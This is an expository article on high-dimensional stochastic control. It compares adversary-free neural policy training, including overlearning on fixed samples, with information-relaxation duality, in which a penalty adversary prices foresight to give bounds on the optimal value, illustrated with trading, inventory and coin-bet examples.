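# Adversarial reinforcement learning for high-dimensional stochastic control, and min-max views of robustness

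## Stochastic control and what an adversary can be asked to do

Stochastic control is the mathematical study of how to make a series of decisions in a system that also changes at random. A trader buying a large block of shares over a few hours faces such a problem, as does a wind farm operator deciding each hour whether to store power or sell it. Each decision affects the situation in which the next one is made. Stochastic control overlaps with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and observing rewards. *Dual Approaches to Stochastic Control via SPDEs and the Pathwise Hopf Formula* (Laurière and Yang, 2026) treats RL as a set of methods for solving stochastic control problems.

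Over the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks on control problems with dozens of variables. Some add an adversary, an opponent whose choices worsen the result for the controller, which is whoever or whatever picks the actions. The term covers two different kinds of opponent. One damages the system, and the controller has to cope. The other penalizes the controller for knowing the future, without changing the system, and this sets an upper limit on how well any controller could do.

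### The parts of a control problem

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard discrete-time set-up. Time runs from 0 to a final date $T$, the horizon. The state $s_t$ is a list of numbers that holds everything about the present situation that matters for what comes next. The controller picks an action $a_t$ from a permitted set and collects a reward $r_t(s_t, a_t)$. Then some noise $\xi_{t+1}$ arrives, and the system moves to

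$$s_{t+1} = f_t(s_t, a_t, \xi_{t+1}).$$

At the horizon, the controller collects a final reward $R(s_T)$. The function $f_t$ and the noise distribution make up the nominal model, the dynamics that the designer assumes to be true.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the total reward it earns on average:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t(s_t, \pi_t) + R(s_T) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

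The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the largest value that any permitted policy reaches. A good deal hangs on the word "permitted".

For example, in the test problem of Chen and colleagues, a trader must buy a fixed number of shares in each of ten stocks within 20 periods. Every purchase permanently raises the stock's price, so the size and timing of each order affect the price of all later ones. Three signals help predict price movements. The state consists of the ten latest prices, the three signals and the ten amounts still to buy, 23 numbers in all, and the action is a list of ten order sizes. Because the trader minimises a cost, every inequality below is reversed for this problem, so a method that gives an upper bound on reward gives a lower bound on cost here.

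### Bellman's equation and the size of the table

Richard Bellman's method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the horizon. At time $T$ nothing remains to decide, so the optimal value is just $R(s)$. At every earlier time,

$$V^*_t(s) = \max_{a}\left\{ r_t(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_{t+1}\big(f_t(s,a,\xi_{t+1})\big)\right]\right\}.$$

This is the Bellman equation. The optimal value function $V^*_t$ gives the best expected total reward obtainable when starting in state $s$ at time $t$. The two terms in the braces are the immediate reward of an action and the expected value of the next state. Anyone who knows $V^*_{t+1}$ can find the best action at time $t$ by solving a one-step problem. The continuous-time counterpart, which Laurière and Yang use, is a partial differential equation called the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation.

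$V^*_t$ is hard to store because it is a function with a value for every state. The textbook method uses a grid, computing the value at every combination of a few points along each coordinate and interpolating between them. This is fast for one or two coordinates, but ten points on each of the trader's 23 coordinates give $10^{23}$ states. A computer that handled a billion states a second would need about three million years for each of the trader's 20 periods, and ten points per price is still a coarse grid. At each state, the computer also has to average over 13 noise terms (one for each price and each signal) and search over ten order sizes.

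Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality, and Han and E (2016) point out in *Deep Learning Approximation for Stochastic Control Problems* that he coined it in this context. The term has since spread to most of statistics and machine learning.

A high-dimensional problem can still be tractable. If the trader may sell as well as buy, dynamic programming solves the execution problem exactly. Prices respond linearly to orders in this model, so the value function is quadratic, and a quadratic in 23 variables has only 300 coefficients. With the ordinary constraint that the trader may not sell, no closed form exists. The hard cases have both many coordinates and a value function whose shape is not known in advance.

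Simulation avoids part of the difficulty. To estimate a policy's value, one draws a random path of noise, runs the system along it, adds up the rewards, and averages over many such paths. Brown and Smith (2022), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, note that the effort typically scales well with the number of state variables. But the average estimates only that policy's value, which is at most the optimal value. Suppose a policy earns 90 in simulation. The best possible policy might earn 91 or 200, and simulating the same policy further cannot distinguish the two cases. Neural networks add to the uncertainty because, as Laurière and Yang observe, one often cannot determine the size of their approximation error from theory.

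### What the controller may know

A real controller does not know the future, so control theory requires its policy to be non-anticipative, meaning that the action at time $t$ depends only on what the controller has observed by then. If two paths of noise agree up to time $t$ and differ afterwards, the policy must take the same action at time $t$ on both. When placing an order, the trader has seen past prices and the current signals, but not the random shock that will hit the price of that order. $V^*$ is the maximum over non-anticipative policies. When the noise terms are independent of each other, as Chen and colleagues assume, the best such policy needs only the current state and the date.

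Take the smallest possible example. A controller calls a fair coin and earns 1 for a correct call and 0 otherwise. Every non-anticipative policy is worth exactly 1/2. A controller that has seen the toss earns 1 every time. The general reason is that a controller with foresight can pick the best actions for each path of noise separately, while a real policy has to act before it knows which path it is on, so the average with foresight is never below the optimal value and is usually a value that no real policy can reach. In symbols, the maximum moves inside the expectation:

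$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t(s_t,a_t) + R(s_T)\right)\right] \;\ge\; V^*(s_0).$$

So foresight gives an upper bound on the optimal value, which simulating a policy cannot. It also simplifies the computation, because the problem is deterministic once the noise is known. Brown and Smith warn that this bound is often too loose to be of much use. In the coin game, the bound is 1 but the true value is 1/2.

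### Games and the order of moves

A two-person zero-sum game consists of a set of strategies for each player and a payoff that one player gains and the other loses. *Games and Duality*, a chapter of course notes from the University of Washington, describes a chess strategy as a book of replies to every position that might come up, with each player picking one book before the first move. A control policy is the same kind of object, so a problem with many stages still fits into a game with one choice per player.

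Write $J(\pi, w)$ for the controller's payoff when the controller uses $\pi$ and the adversary uses $w$. The controller maximises $J$ and the adversary minimises it. If the controller has to commit first and the adversary replies knowing that choice, the outcome is the max-min value. If the adversary commits first, it is the min-max value. Always,

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{w} J(\pi,w) \;\le\; \min_{w}\max_{\pi} J(\pi,w),$$

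since whoever moves second has more to go on and can do no worse for it.

The coin shows how wide the gap can be when an opponent places it by hand. If the caller commits first, the opponent turns up the other face and the caller gets 0. If the opponent commits first and the caller may look, the caller gets 1. The order of moves stops mattering if both players can randomise and the second mover sees the other's odds but not the outcome. A caller who picks heads half the time then gets 1/2 on average whatever the opponent does, and an opponent who places the coin at random holds any caller to 1/2.

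A pair of strategies $(\bar\pi, \bar w)$ like that one is a saddle point:

$$J(\pi,\bar w) \;\le\; J(\bar\pi,\bar w) \;\le\; J(\bar\pi, w) \quad \text{for all } \pi \text{ and } w.$$

At a saddle point, neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and either could announce its strategy in advance without losing anything. A saddle point exists exactly when the max-min and min-max problems both have solutions and their values agree. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare identify this agreement as the key question about such problems, and the usual sufficient conditions involve some form of convexity. Without those conditions, the two values can differ even in practical settings. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) deals with a controller that must respect a constraint as well as earn reward. The opponent that most reduces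 the reward need not be the one that most violates the constraint, so one cannot combine the two aims into a single min-max problem with a weight on each, which is the standard method when there is no adversary.

Games also arise in problems with no real opponent. *Games and Duality* gives the example of a firm that wants the cheapest plan within fixed supplies of several resources. Suppose the firm can exceed these limits, but an opponent, the market, sets a price for each resource. The firm buys what it needs beyond its supply and sells what it doesn't use. If the problem is convex and meets some mild further conditions, there are prices at which a cheapest plan stays within the limits. The opponent who sets prices then replaces the constraint. Non-anticipativity is also a constraint, and one can put a price on violating it.

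### Three positions

Many researchers see no need for an adversary. Han and E give each time step its own small neural network, which turns the state into an action. They run the whole chain on simulated noise and adjust the networks until the average total cost stops falling, without using a value function or an adversary. More recently, *Learning to Solve Stochastic Controls with Unknown Drifts and Running Rewards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops adversary-free algorithms for cases where the controller knows neither the system's drift nor the running rewards. Such training should produce a good policy, but it leaves open how close that policy is to the best possible one, because the simulated value of a policy bounds the optimum from one side only.

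Chen and colleagues use an adversary to obtain an upper bound on $V^*$. They let the controller see the whole path of noise before it acts, as in the inequality for foresight above, and the adversary sets a penalty for using that knowledge. In the execution problem, the trader would know every future price shock and be penalized for trading on it. The adversary chooses the penalty that leaves the controller with the lowest expected reward, provided that the penalty does not reduce the average reward of any non-anticipative policy. Every penalty that meets this condition gives a valid upper bound on $V^*$, and the best one gives $V^*$ itself, a result known as strong duality. Comparing the bound with a policy's simulated value shows how much room for improvement could remain. The bound applies only to the nominal model, because this adversary does not change the dynamics. If the price model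 is wrong, the bound may not hold in the real market.

That last worry is the starting point of robust control, where a disturbance adversary chooses forces, noise or probabilities from an allowed range. In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries*, the adversary has its own policy, and the next state depends on both its action and the controller's. For the trader, such an adversary would move the prices. The controller commits to a policy first and the adversary responds with the worst disturbance it can choose, which is the max-min order. The resulting value is a lower bound on what the policy earns, on average, against any disturbance in the range. This protects against errors in the model that fall within that range. The penalty adversary instead moves first. It sets its penalties, the controller responds with full knowledge of them and of the noise, and the resulting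 value is an upper bound.

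## The case for training on simulated paths without an adversary

The approach without an adversary is the easiest of the three to set up because it needs only a simulator of the nominal model and standard software for training neural networks. Most later versions keep the design that Han and E published in 2016.

### How the training works

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights of the policy network, and $G(\theta,\xi)$ for the total reward that the resulting policy earns along one path of noise $\xi=(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_T)$. At each training step, the computer draws $M$ noise paths, runs the system along every one of them with the network supplying the actions, and averages the total rewards. It then shifts the weights in the direction that raises this average fastest:

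$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \gamma\, \nabla_\theta\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} G(\theta,\xi^{(m)}),$$

with a small step size $\gamma$.

Computing this gradient requires known dynamics. Changing the weights used at time 3 changes the action at that time, which changes the state at time 4 and, through it, every later action and reward. Backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks, traces these effects through the whole chain. Han and E therefore treat the control problem as one very deep network, in which trainable layers turn each state into an action and connections without weights represent the dynamics and the costs. A problem with 30 periods gives a network of 120 layers. To handle constraints, they add a penalty for each violation during training, then project the actions onto the permitted set.

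They tested this on a trading problem much like the one described earlier, in the exactly solvable version where the trader may sell as well as buy. The trained policies' trading costs were 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.9% above the exact optimum for 20, 25 and 30 periods. Training took 10 to 15 minutes on a desktop computer without a graphics card. In a wind storage problem, the policy earned 100.2% of the reward of a dynamic programming table over 10 periods, and 99.5% over 15. The table is optimal only among policies on a grid, so a network with continuous actions can beat it.

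Others have since extended the method. *Random Feature Neural Networks for Stochastic Optimal Control* (He, Filipovic and Gonon, 2026) counts deep hedging among these extensions. In deep hedging, the network learns to offset the risk of a financial contract under transaction costs and trading limits, and the objective is a risk measure instead of a plain average. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Stochastic Control Problems with Delay* (2021) covers systems in which past states still affect the present. Many versions replace the separate networks with a single one that takes time as an input. This saves memory, and according to *Recent Developments in Machine Learning Methods for Stochastic Control and Games* (2023), the single network should also work reasonably well at times between the training dates.

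### Why it copes with many variables

The method trains on the states that simulated paths reach instead of on a grid. An extra state variable adds one input to the network, whereas it would multiply the size of a grid. The method stores no value function, and its training loop needs no search over actions because the network produces an action in a single pass. The paths are independent, so a computer can simulate thousands of them in parallel.

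Han and E's largest test had 50 storage devices, giving 52 state variables and 150 action variables. Going from 30 devices to 50 increased training time by about half, from 6,672 to 10,219 seconds.

Neural networks can also be used within dynamic programming. *Deep neural networks algorithms for stochastic control problems on finite horizon* (Huré, Pham and colleagues, 2018) works backwards from the last date, fitting a policy network at each date and then estimating the value function by regression. Errors at later dates carry over to earlier ones. The direct method avoids this by training the policies for all dates together on the total reward.

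### How a policy can learn the future

The direct method assumes that the average over sampled paths approximates the average over all paths. Reppen and Soner (2022), in *Deep Empirical Risk Minimization in finance*, showed that this assumption can fail badly when training reuses a fixed set of $n$ noise paths. They call this method deep empirical risk minimisation (DERM), and Chen and colleagues later compared it with their own adversarial algorithm.

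The argument compares three values. Two are familiar: the average reward with foresight, $V^{\text{ant}}$, and the optimal value $V^*$, which is strictly lower in every non-trivial problem. (Reppen and Soner work with costs, so their inequality runs the other way.) The third is the in-sample value $\hat V_{k,n}$, the highest average reward that a network of size $k$ can reach on the $n$ training paths. One would hope to find $\hat V_{k,n}$ close to $V^*$. Instead, if the sample stays fixed and the network grows,

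$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\hat V_{k,n} \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} G\big(a,\xi^{(i)}\big),$$

where $G(a,\xi)$ is now the total reward from a fixed list of actions $a$. The right-hand side is the perfect-foresight bound computed on the sample, and with more paths it approaches $V^{\text{ant}}$. The proof assumes bounded, continuous dynamics and rewards, networks that can approximate any continuous policy, and training paths that never share a noise value at the same date.

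This can happen even though the network receives nothing from the future when it picks an action, because training on complete paths stores information about the future in the weights. In the coin game, suppose that the controller sees an irrelevant random number before each call. A training set of 1,000 rounds then holds 1,000 different numbers, each with a recorded toss. A large enough network can fit a function that calls heads at every number whose toss came up heads, and tails at the others. This function is a legitimate non-anticipative policy, because the call depends only on the number. It scores 1 per round on the training set and 1/2 on new rounds.

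Reppen and Soner call this overlearning. In the simplest cases it is ordinary overfitting. In one of their examples, a producer sees the first of two random demands and must then set production to match the total. If the goal is to minimize squared error, this is a regression of total demand on first demand, and a large network can reduce the training error to almost zero by fitting the second demand. The problem is worse for an investor with no limit on positions, because the best policy on the training data bets enormous sums on the recorded direction of each return, and the same bets can be ruinous on new data.

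Reppen and Soner's main experiment uses an investment problem with a known solution. An investor sees the first-period returns on a set of stocks and then picks a portfolio for the second period. The second-period returns are independent of the first, so the optimal portfolio does not depend on the first-period returns, and any dependence on them is overlearning. The network had three hidden layers of ten units each. They stopped training once results on a separate data set stopped improving. They measured results by the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that the investor would value as highly as the risky portfolio.

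The table compares the trained policy with the true optimum on the same data, averaged over 15 or 30 runs. The last column follows from the reported gap between results on training data and new data.

| Stocks | Training paths | Above the optimum on training paths | Below the optimum on new paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 40 | 100,000 | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 70 | 100,000 | 7.3% | 8.3% |
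| 100 | 100,000 | 10.1% | 13.5% |
| 100 | 250,000 | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 500,000 | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 2,000,000 | 0.5% | 0.6% |

In every row, the policy loses more on new paths than it seemed to gain on the old ones. The theorem is about networks of unlimited size, but the networks used here were tiny. The problem favours overlearning in one respect, since the state contains nothing useful, but Reppen and Soner say they chose return parameters for which overlearning is not particularly easy.

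More stocks also mean more weights in the first layer, which might have explained the trend. To check, they widened the first layer in the smaller problems until every network had as many weights as the one for 100 stocks. The gap between training data and new data was then 4 percentage points with 10 stocks, 15 with 40, 22 with 70 and 24 with 100, so most of the effect comes from the dimension itself. Training points are easier to tell apart in more dimensions, so it is easier to fit a separate action to each. This is a drawback because the method's main attraction is that it handles many dimensions.

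### Fresh paths, early stopping and smaller networks

The theorem concerns a growing network trained on a fixed sample, and its conclusion reverses when the sample grows instead and the network stays fixed. Reppen and Soner prove that, under standard conditions, the in-sample value and the value on new paths then both converge to the best value the network can reach. The lower half of the table shows this convergence.

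Anyone with a simulator can train without using any path twice. A network cannot memorise a path it is trained on only once, and each gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the true one. Bokanowski, Chassagneux and colleagues (2026) train this way in *Neural feedback approximation for stochastic control with degenerate diffusions*. In a two-dimensional problem with a known solution, they drew 100,000 new paths at each of 100,000 training steps, ten billion in all, and then evaluated the trained policy on independent paths. The remaining error shrank at about the rate expected from the time step alone, down to roughly 0.00001, so any overlearning was too small to see.

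A designer who accepts the nominal model can therefore avoid overlearning by simulating more paths, given enough computing time. Overlearning remains a serious problem for anyone who has only records, such as 20 years of prices or wind speeds. They can fit a simulator to the records and draw as many paths as they like, but any error in the fitted model then passes into the policy.

Early stopping helps less, and the results in the table already include it. Without it, training on 100,000 paths with 100 stocks took the in-sample result to 26% above the optimum after 100 passes through the data and 30% after 200. The average gap between in-sample results and results on new data grew to 112 percentage points and then 316. Early stopping avoids this severe overfitting but still leaves the 13.5% shortfall.

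A smaller network has less room to memorise, but it may also be unable to represent a good policy. He and colleagues work out this trade-off for networks whose hidden weights stay at random values, so that only the output layer learns. With $N$ hidden units for each action variable and $n$ paths, the expected gap in cost between the trained policy and a chosen benchmark policy is at most of order

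$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N} + \sqrt{\frac{N(1+\log N)}{n}}.$$

The first term comes from what the network cannot represent and the second from the finite sample. Up to a constant, the best width is about $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, or around 270 units for a million paths. At that width the bound falls roughly as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes about 16 times as many paths. The constants grow only polynomially with the dimension, as long as those describing the benchmark policy do too. The result assumes that training finds the exact optimum on the sample. In the paper's experiments, freezing the hidden weights helped when paths were scarce.

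Baros, Cohen and Reisinger (2025), in *Mean-Field Generalisation Bounds for Learning Controls in Stochastic Environments*, keep the large network and change the objective. They assume $n$ independent recorded paths $Z$ of something that the controller does not influence, such as wind or prices, with an unknown distribution. The costs and the effect of each action are known. They train a network with one hidden layer for each date, from the last date backwards, and add an entropy term to the cost. This term grows as the distribution of the weights moves away from a fixed reference distribution. The expected difference between the cost on new paths and the cost on the training paths is then at most

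$$\frac{c}{n}\cdot\frac{2\beta^2}{\sigma^2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(1+\|Z\|)^{A}\big], \qquad A \le 4T+14,$$

where $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$ is the weight on the entropy term. The number of hidden units does not appear, because the theory treats the network as infinitely wide.

The assumptions are demanding. The remaining cost at each date must be convex in the distribution of the weights, which holds for linear dynamics with convex costs but not in general. Baros and colleagues call this "somewhat restrictive", though they expect mild violations to do little harm in practice. The bound is also finite only if the noise has a finite moment of order $4T+14$, where $T$ is the number of time steps. With 50 steps, this is the 214th moment, which would not be finite for heavy-tailed returns.

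Their experiments go well beyond what the theory guarantees. On an investment problem like Reppen and Soner's, with ten stocks, the gap between performance on training data and on new data grew very large without the entropy term. With it, the gap was small even with eight training paths and shrank roughly as $1/n$. They also trained a policy to steer a boat around an obstacle in a random crosswind over 50 steps, using 100 simulated winds. The regularised policy performed well under 1,000 new winds, while an unregularised one hit the obstacle under a wind outside its training set.

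### How far the policy is from the best one

The bound of Baros and colleagues compares a policy's results on two sets of data, so a policy that performs equally badly on both has no gap. They point out that their scheme may not converge to an optimal control, because it trains the network for each date only on states that a reference policy visits.

Fresh paths give an accurate estimate of what a policy earns, but, as explained earlier, this bounds the optimal value only from below. Theory does not settle how far the policy falls short of the optimum either. Bokanowski and colleagues bound the error of a trained policy by a sum of terms that depend on how well the network can imitate a near-optimal policy on a bounded region, how likely the state is to leave that region, and how far training stopped from the best available weights. The theorem takes the last term as given, and a designer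 cannot determine it from a training curve that has flattened out. The constant multiplying the first two can grow exponentially with the steepness of the policies allowed. If the optimal policy jumps, say from not buying at all to buying at the maximum rate, close imitation may require ever steeper policies, and the theorem gives no rate at which the error falls as the network grows.

Researchers check the method on problems they can solve another way, but Han and E found no other solution to compare with for the 50 storage devices. They call their solution near-optimal because five training runs from different random starting points gave similar rewards, and because the reward rose with the number of devices, as it should. However, five runs of the same method can all fall short of the optimum by the same amount.

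The evidence is better for optimal stopping, where the only decision is when to stop, as with an option that its holder may exercise early. Reppen and Soner cite work by Becker, Cheridito and Jentzen, whose trained policies came very close to an upper bound on the optimal value in problems with up to 100 dimensions. The direct method can therefore be nearly optimal in high dimensions, but showing this required a separate dual calculation to obtain the upper bound.

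## The case for an adversary that prices foresight

Information relaxation duality tightens the loose perfect-foresight bound by penalizing the controller for using information about the future. The penalty must be chosen carefully, because a bad one can push the supposed bound below the true value.

### Feasible penalties and weak duality

A penalty $z(a,\xi)$ is a number that depends on the whole list of actions $a=(a_0,\dots,a_{T-1})$ and the whole noise path $\xi$. It is feasible if

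$$\mathbb{E}[z(\pi,\xi)] \le 0 \quad \text{for every non-anticipative policy } \pi.$$

A real controller's penalty therefore averages zero, though it may be large on some paths and negative on others.

As before, let $G(a,\xi)$ be the total reward from the actions $a$ along the path $\xi$. Subtract the penalty, let the controller see the path, and average the best result over all paths:

$$D(z) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a}\big\{G(a,\xi)-z(a,\xi)\big\}\Big].$$

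This average is the dual bound, and the maximisation inside it is the inner problem. For any non-anticipative policy $\pi$,

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[G(\pi,\xi)] &\le \mathbb{E}[G(\pi,\xi)-z(\pi,\xi)]\\ &\le \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\{G(a,\xi)-z(a,\xi)\}\Big]\\ &= D(z).\end{aligned}$$

The first step holds because the policy's expected penalty is zero or less. The second holds because, on each path, the policy's actions form one of the lists over which the maximum is taken. The inequality holds for every non-anticipative policy, including the best one, so $V^*\le D(z)$. Brown and Smith call this weak duality. The proof doesn't require convexity or any assumption about the number of state variables.

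### A bet on a coin

An agent picks a stake $a$ between 0 and 1 before a fair coin toss sets $x$ to $+1$ or $-1$. It then receives $a(x+0.2)$. Without foresight, a stake of $a$ earns $0.2a$ on average, so the best stake is 1 and the true value is 0.2. If the agent can see the toss in advance without penalty, it stakes 1 when $x=+1$, earning 1.2, and stakes nothing when $x=-1$. Its average is then 0.6, three times the true value.

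Now charge the agent $c\cdot a\cdot x$ for some fixed number $c$. A stake chosen before the toss is independent of $x$, so its expected charge is zero and the penalty is feasible. The agent with foresight receives $a\,(x+0.2-cx)$, which gives

$$D(c)=\tfrac12\max(0,\;1.2-c)+\tfrac12\max(0,\;c-0.8).$$

| $c$ | Best stake and net result if $x=+1$ | Best stake and net result if $x=-1$ | Dual bound |
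|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, for 1.2 | 0, for 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1, for 0.7 | 0, for 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 1, for 0.4 | any, for 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1, for 0.2 | 1, for 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | any, for 0 | 1, for 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0, for 0 | 1, for 0.7 | 0.35 |

The bound falls until $c=0.8$, stays at the true value until $c=1.2$, and then rises again, so a larger $c$ is not necessarily a stricter penalty. The bound rises because the penalty is negative when $x=-1$. At $c=1.5$, the agent receives a subsidy of 1.5 for a stake that loses 0.8, so it bets everything on the toss it knows it will lose.

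Each path contributes a maximum of linear functions of $c$, so $D$ is convex, and an adversary who adjusts $c$ downhill cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global. Every $c$ from 0.8 to 1.2 minimises $D$, but simulations would be noisier at some of these values than at others. At $c=0.8$, half of the tosses give 0.4 and half give 0, while at $c=1$ every toss gives exactly 0.2, so a single toss would be enough to find the answer.

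The adversary's charge must be feasible to guarantee an upper bound. Suppose the adversary charged the agent $a$, one unit for each unit staked. An agent with foresight would then net 0.2 on a winning toss and nothing on a losing one, an average of 0.1. This is below the true value, so it is not an upper bound. The flat charge fails because a bettor without foresight would have to pay it too.

### Building a penalty from a value function

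In the coin bet, the right form of penalty was easy to guess. For a general problem, there is a recipe that starts from any functions $W_1,\dots,W_T$ of the state, which Brown and Smith call generating functions. At each date, the penalty charges the value of the state actually reached and refunds the average value over all the states that the same action could have led to:

$$z_W(a,\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(W_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[W_{t+1}(f_t(s_t,a_t,\xi'_{t+1}))\big]\Big).$$

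Here $s_{t+1}$ is the next state under the path's actual noise, and the expectation is over a fresh draw $\xi'_{t+1}$ with $s_t$ and $a_t$ held fixed. A non-anticipative policy picks $a_t$ before the next noise term is revealed, so every bracket averages to zero for any $W$. A controller with foresight can pick actions that suit the coming noise, so it tends to reach better states than average. The penalty subtracts this advantage, as measured by $W$.

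The inner problem with this penalty has a simple recursive form. Let $J_t(s)$ be the best penalised reward from date $t$ onwards on a given path, with $J_T=R$. Then

$$J_t(s)=\max_a\Big\{r_t(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[W_{t+1}(f_t(s,a,\xi'_{t+1}))\big]+J_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-W_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\Big\}.$$

Strong duality follows by backward induction with $W=V^*$. At the horizon, $J_T=R=V^*_T$. If $J_{t+1}=V^*_{t+1}$ on every path, the last two terms cancel, leaving the Bellman equation, so $J_t=V^*_t$. Hence $J_0=V^*_0$ on every path, so the bound is exact and the simulation has no variance. The coin bet is an example if the final state is the agent's winnings, $s_1=a(x+0.2)$, and the final reward is $s_1$. Then $V^*_1(s)=s$, and the penalty is $a(x+0.2)-0.2a=ax$, which is the case $c=1$.

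In practice, $V^*$ is unknown, so the generating function $W$ is an approximation. It can be inaccurate in some respects without harm. For example, adding a constant to $W_{t+1}$ changes nothing because the constant cancels. But $W$ should accurately capture the differences in value between possible next states.

Brown and Smith show that even a crude penalty can give a bound close to the optimum. In their inventory problem, a shop orders stock over five periods and pays for orders, leftover stock and unmet demand. The shop minimises cost, so the bounds are lower bounds. Their "smoothing" penalty does not account for future periods. It replaces each period's cost by its expected value given the order. With highly variable (geometric) demand, the lowest achievable expected cost is 607.14. Foresight without a penalty gives a bound of 248.00, or 41% of the optimum, and the smoothing penalty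 raises it to 599.85. With steadier (Poisson) demand, the optimum is 293.94 and the smoothing bound is 292.58. The bound without a penalty is still 248.00, because a shop that knows all demands orders what it will sell, so its expected cost depends only on mean demand.

One can also reveal less of the future to the controller. In a variant of the problem, ordering costs and mean demand drift at random. Revealing all future noise gives a bound of 300.00, against an optimum of 644.45 with geometric demand. Revealing only the future costs and mean demands, but not the demands themselves, gives 636.65 with no penalty. The inner problem is harder, though, because the controller still faces uncertain demand, so each simulated path requires solving a small stochastic dynamic program.

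### The penalty as a Lagrange multiplier

An agent who sees the toss really chooses two stakes, $a_+$ for a win and $a_-$ for a loss. Non-anticipativity is the constraint $a_+=a_-$. Written out, the penalised average in the coin bet is

$$\tfrac12\,(1.2\,a_+-0.8\,a_-)\;-\;\tfrac{c}{2}\,(a_+-a_-).$$

This is a Lagrangian, and its multiplier $c/2$ plays the same role as the market prices of the firm's scarce resources. A problem with more dates has a constraint of this kind wherever two noise paths agree up to some date and separate later.

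*Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Rockafellar and Wets, who in 1976 attached a multiplier to the non-anticipativity requirement in multi-stage stochastic programs and showed that it can be a martingale, a process whose expected next change is always zero. Davis, partly with Zervos, later used such multipliers to recover the optimal controls of linear-quadratic problems path by path. Rogers (2002) and Haugh and Kogan (2004) then independently used similar martingales to bound the price of American options, which holders may exercise early. In 2007, Rogers gave a dual Lagrangian form for discrete-time controlled Markov processes. Brown, Smith and Sun generalized the theory in 2010 to cover arbitrary rewards, partial as well as full foresight, and penalties of any shape.

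That last generalisation matters because Lagrangian duality normally leaves a gap when a problem is not convex. The stochastic programming version typically assumes convexity and uses penalties linear in the actions. When penalties can take any form, the gap always closes, and Brown and Smith give an almost trivial proof. Take $z(a,\xi)=G(a,\xi)-V^*$. No real policy earns more than $V^*$ on average, so this penalty is feasible, and subtracting it from the reward leaves exactly $V^*$ whatever the controller does. This proves that a perfect penalty exists, though this one is useless for computation.

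Linear penalties are still useful in practice. When $W$ is concave, the inner problem contains the difference of two concave functions and may be hard to solve, even if the original problem was convex. Brown and Smith keep the inner problem convex by replacing $W$ with its linear approximation around some non-anticipative policy. For a convex problem, linearising $V^*$ around an optimal policy still gives an exact bound in principle.

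### Who moves when

Strong duality turns the control problem into a game:

$$V^*=\min_{z\ \text{feasible}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\{G(a,\xi)-z(a,\xi)\}\Big].$$

The penalty adversary moves first. With access to the model but not to the noise path, it sets a penalty for every combination of actions and noise. The path is then drawn at random. The controller sees both the path and the penalties, and picks all its actions at once.

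Suppose instead that the controller commits first to a plan, possibly one that uses foresight, and the adversary then picks the penalty. If the plan is the optimal non-anticipative policy, no feasible penalty can lower its expected payoff, so the controller gets at least $V^*$. It cannot get more, because moving first is never an advantage and the original order already gives $V^*$. The value is therefore the same in either order, and the optimal policy and the ideal penalty form a saddle point. In the coin bet, if an agent committed to staking more on wins than on losses, the adversary would respond with an arbitrarily large $c$.

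Complementary slackness means that, at a saddle point, the optimal policy's penalty averages zero and no plan with foresight does better against the same penalty. In the table for the coin bet, for example, staking 1 on both outcomes is an optimal response for $c$ between 0.8 and 1.2, even though the agent knows the toss.

If the penalty is imperfect, the controller still gains from looking ahead, and how it uses that foresight can point to a better policy. Brown, Smith and Sun studied an inventory problem in which demand depends on a market state that the manager cannot observe. The controller with foresight cut its orders before demand fell, while their short-sighted policy kept ordering too much. This suggested a new policy that allowed for a possible fall in demand.

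### Continuous time

Many control problems are diffusions, in which the state moves continuously under a drift and a stream of tiny random shocks. Over a short interval, the difference between $W$ at the next state and its expected value reduces to the gradient of $W$ multiplied by the random shock. Ye and Zhou (2013), in *Information Relaxation and Dual Formulation of Controlled Markov Diffusions*, add up these terms. With $W=V^*$, they obtain an optimal penalty of the form

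$$\int_0^T \nabla V^*(t,x_t)^{\top}\sigma(t,x_t)\,dB_t,$$

where $B$ is Brownian motion, the source of the shocks, and $\sigma$ sets their size. An approximate penalty thus needs only an approximate gradient. Ye and Zhou use this form to design cheap penalties for a discretised portfolio problem, with small gaps between the resulting upper bounds and the values of known policies. Their actions affect the drift but not $\sigma$. Foresight also causes a technical problem here, since ordinary stochastic calculus assumes that nobody looks ahead, and they have to define what the equation means for a controller who does.

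The problem is harder when actions can change the size of the shocks. *Duality methods in stochastic optimal control* (2026) gives two dual descriptions of the value function for general problems, including singular control. It notes that the path-by-path problems in one of these descriptions may degenerate when the controller influences the diffusion term.

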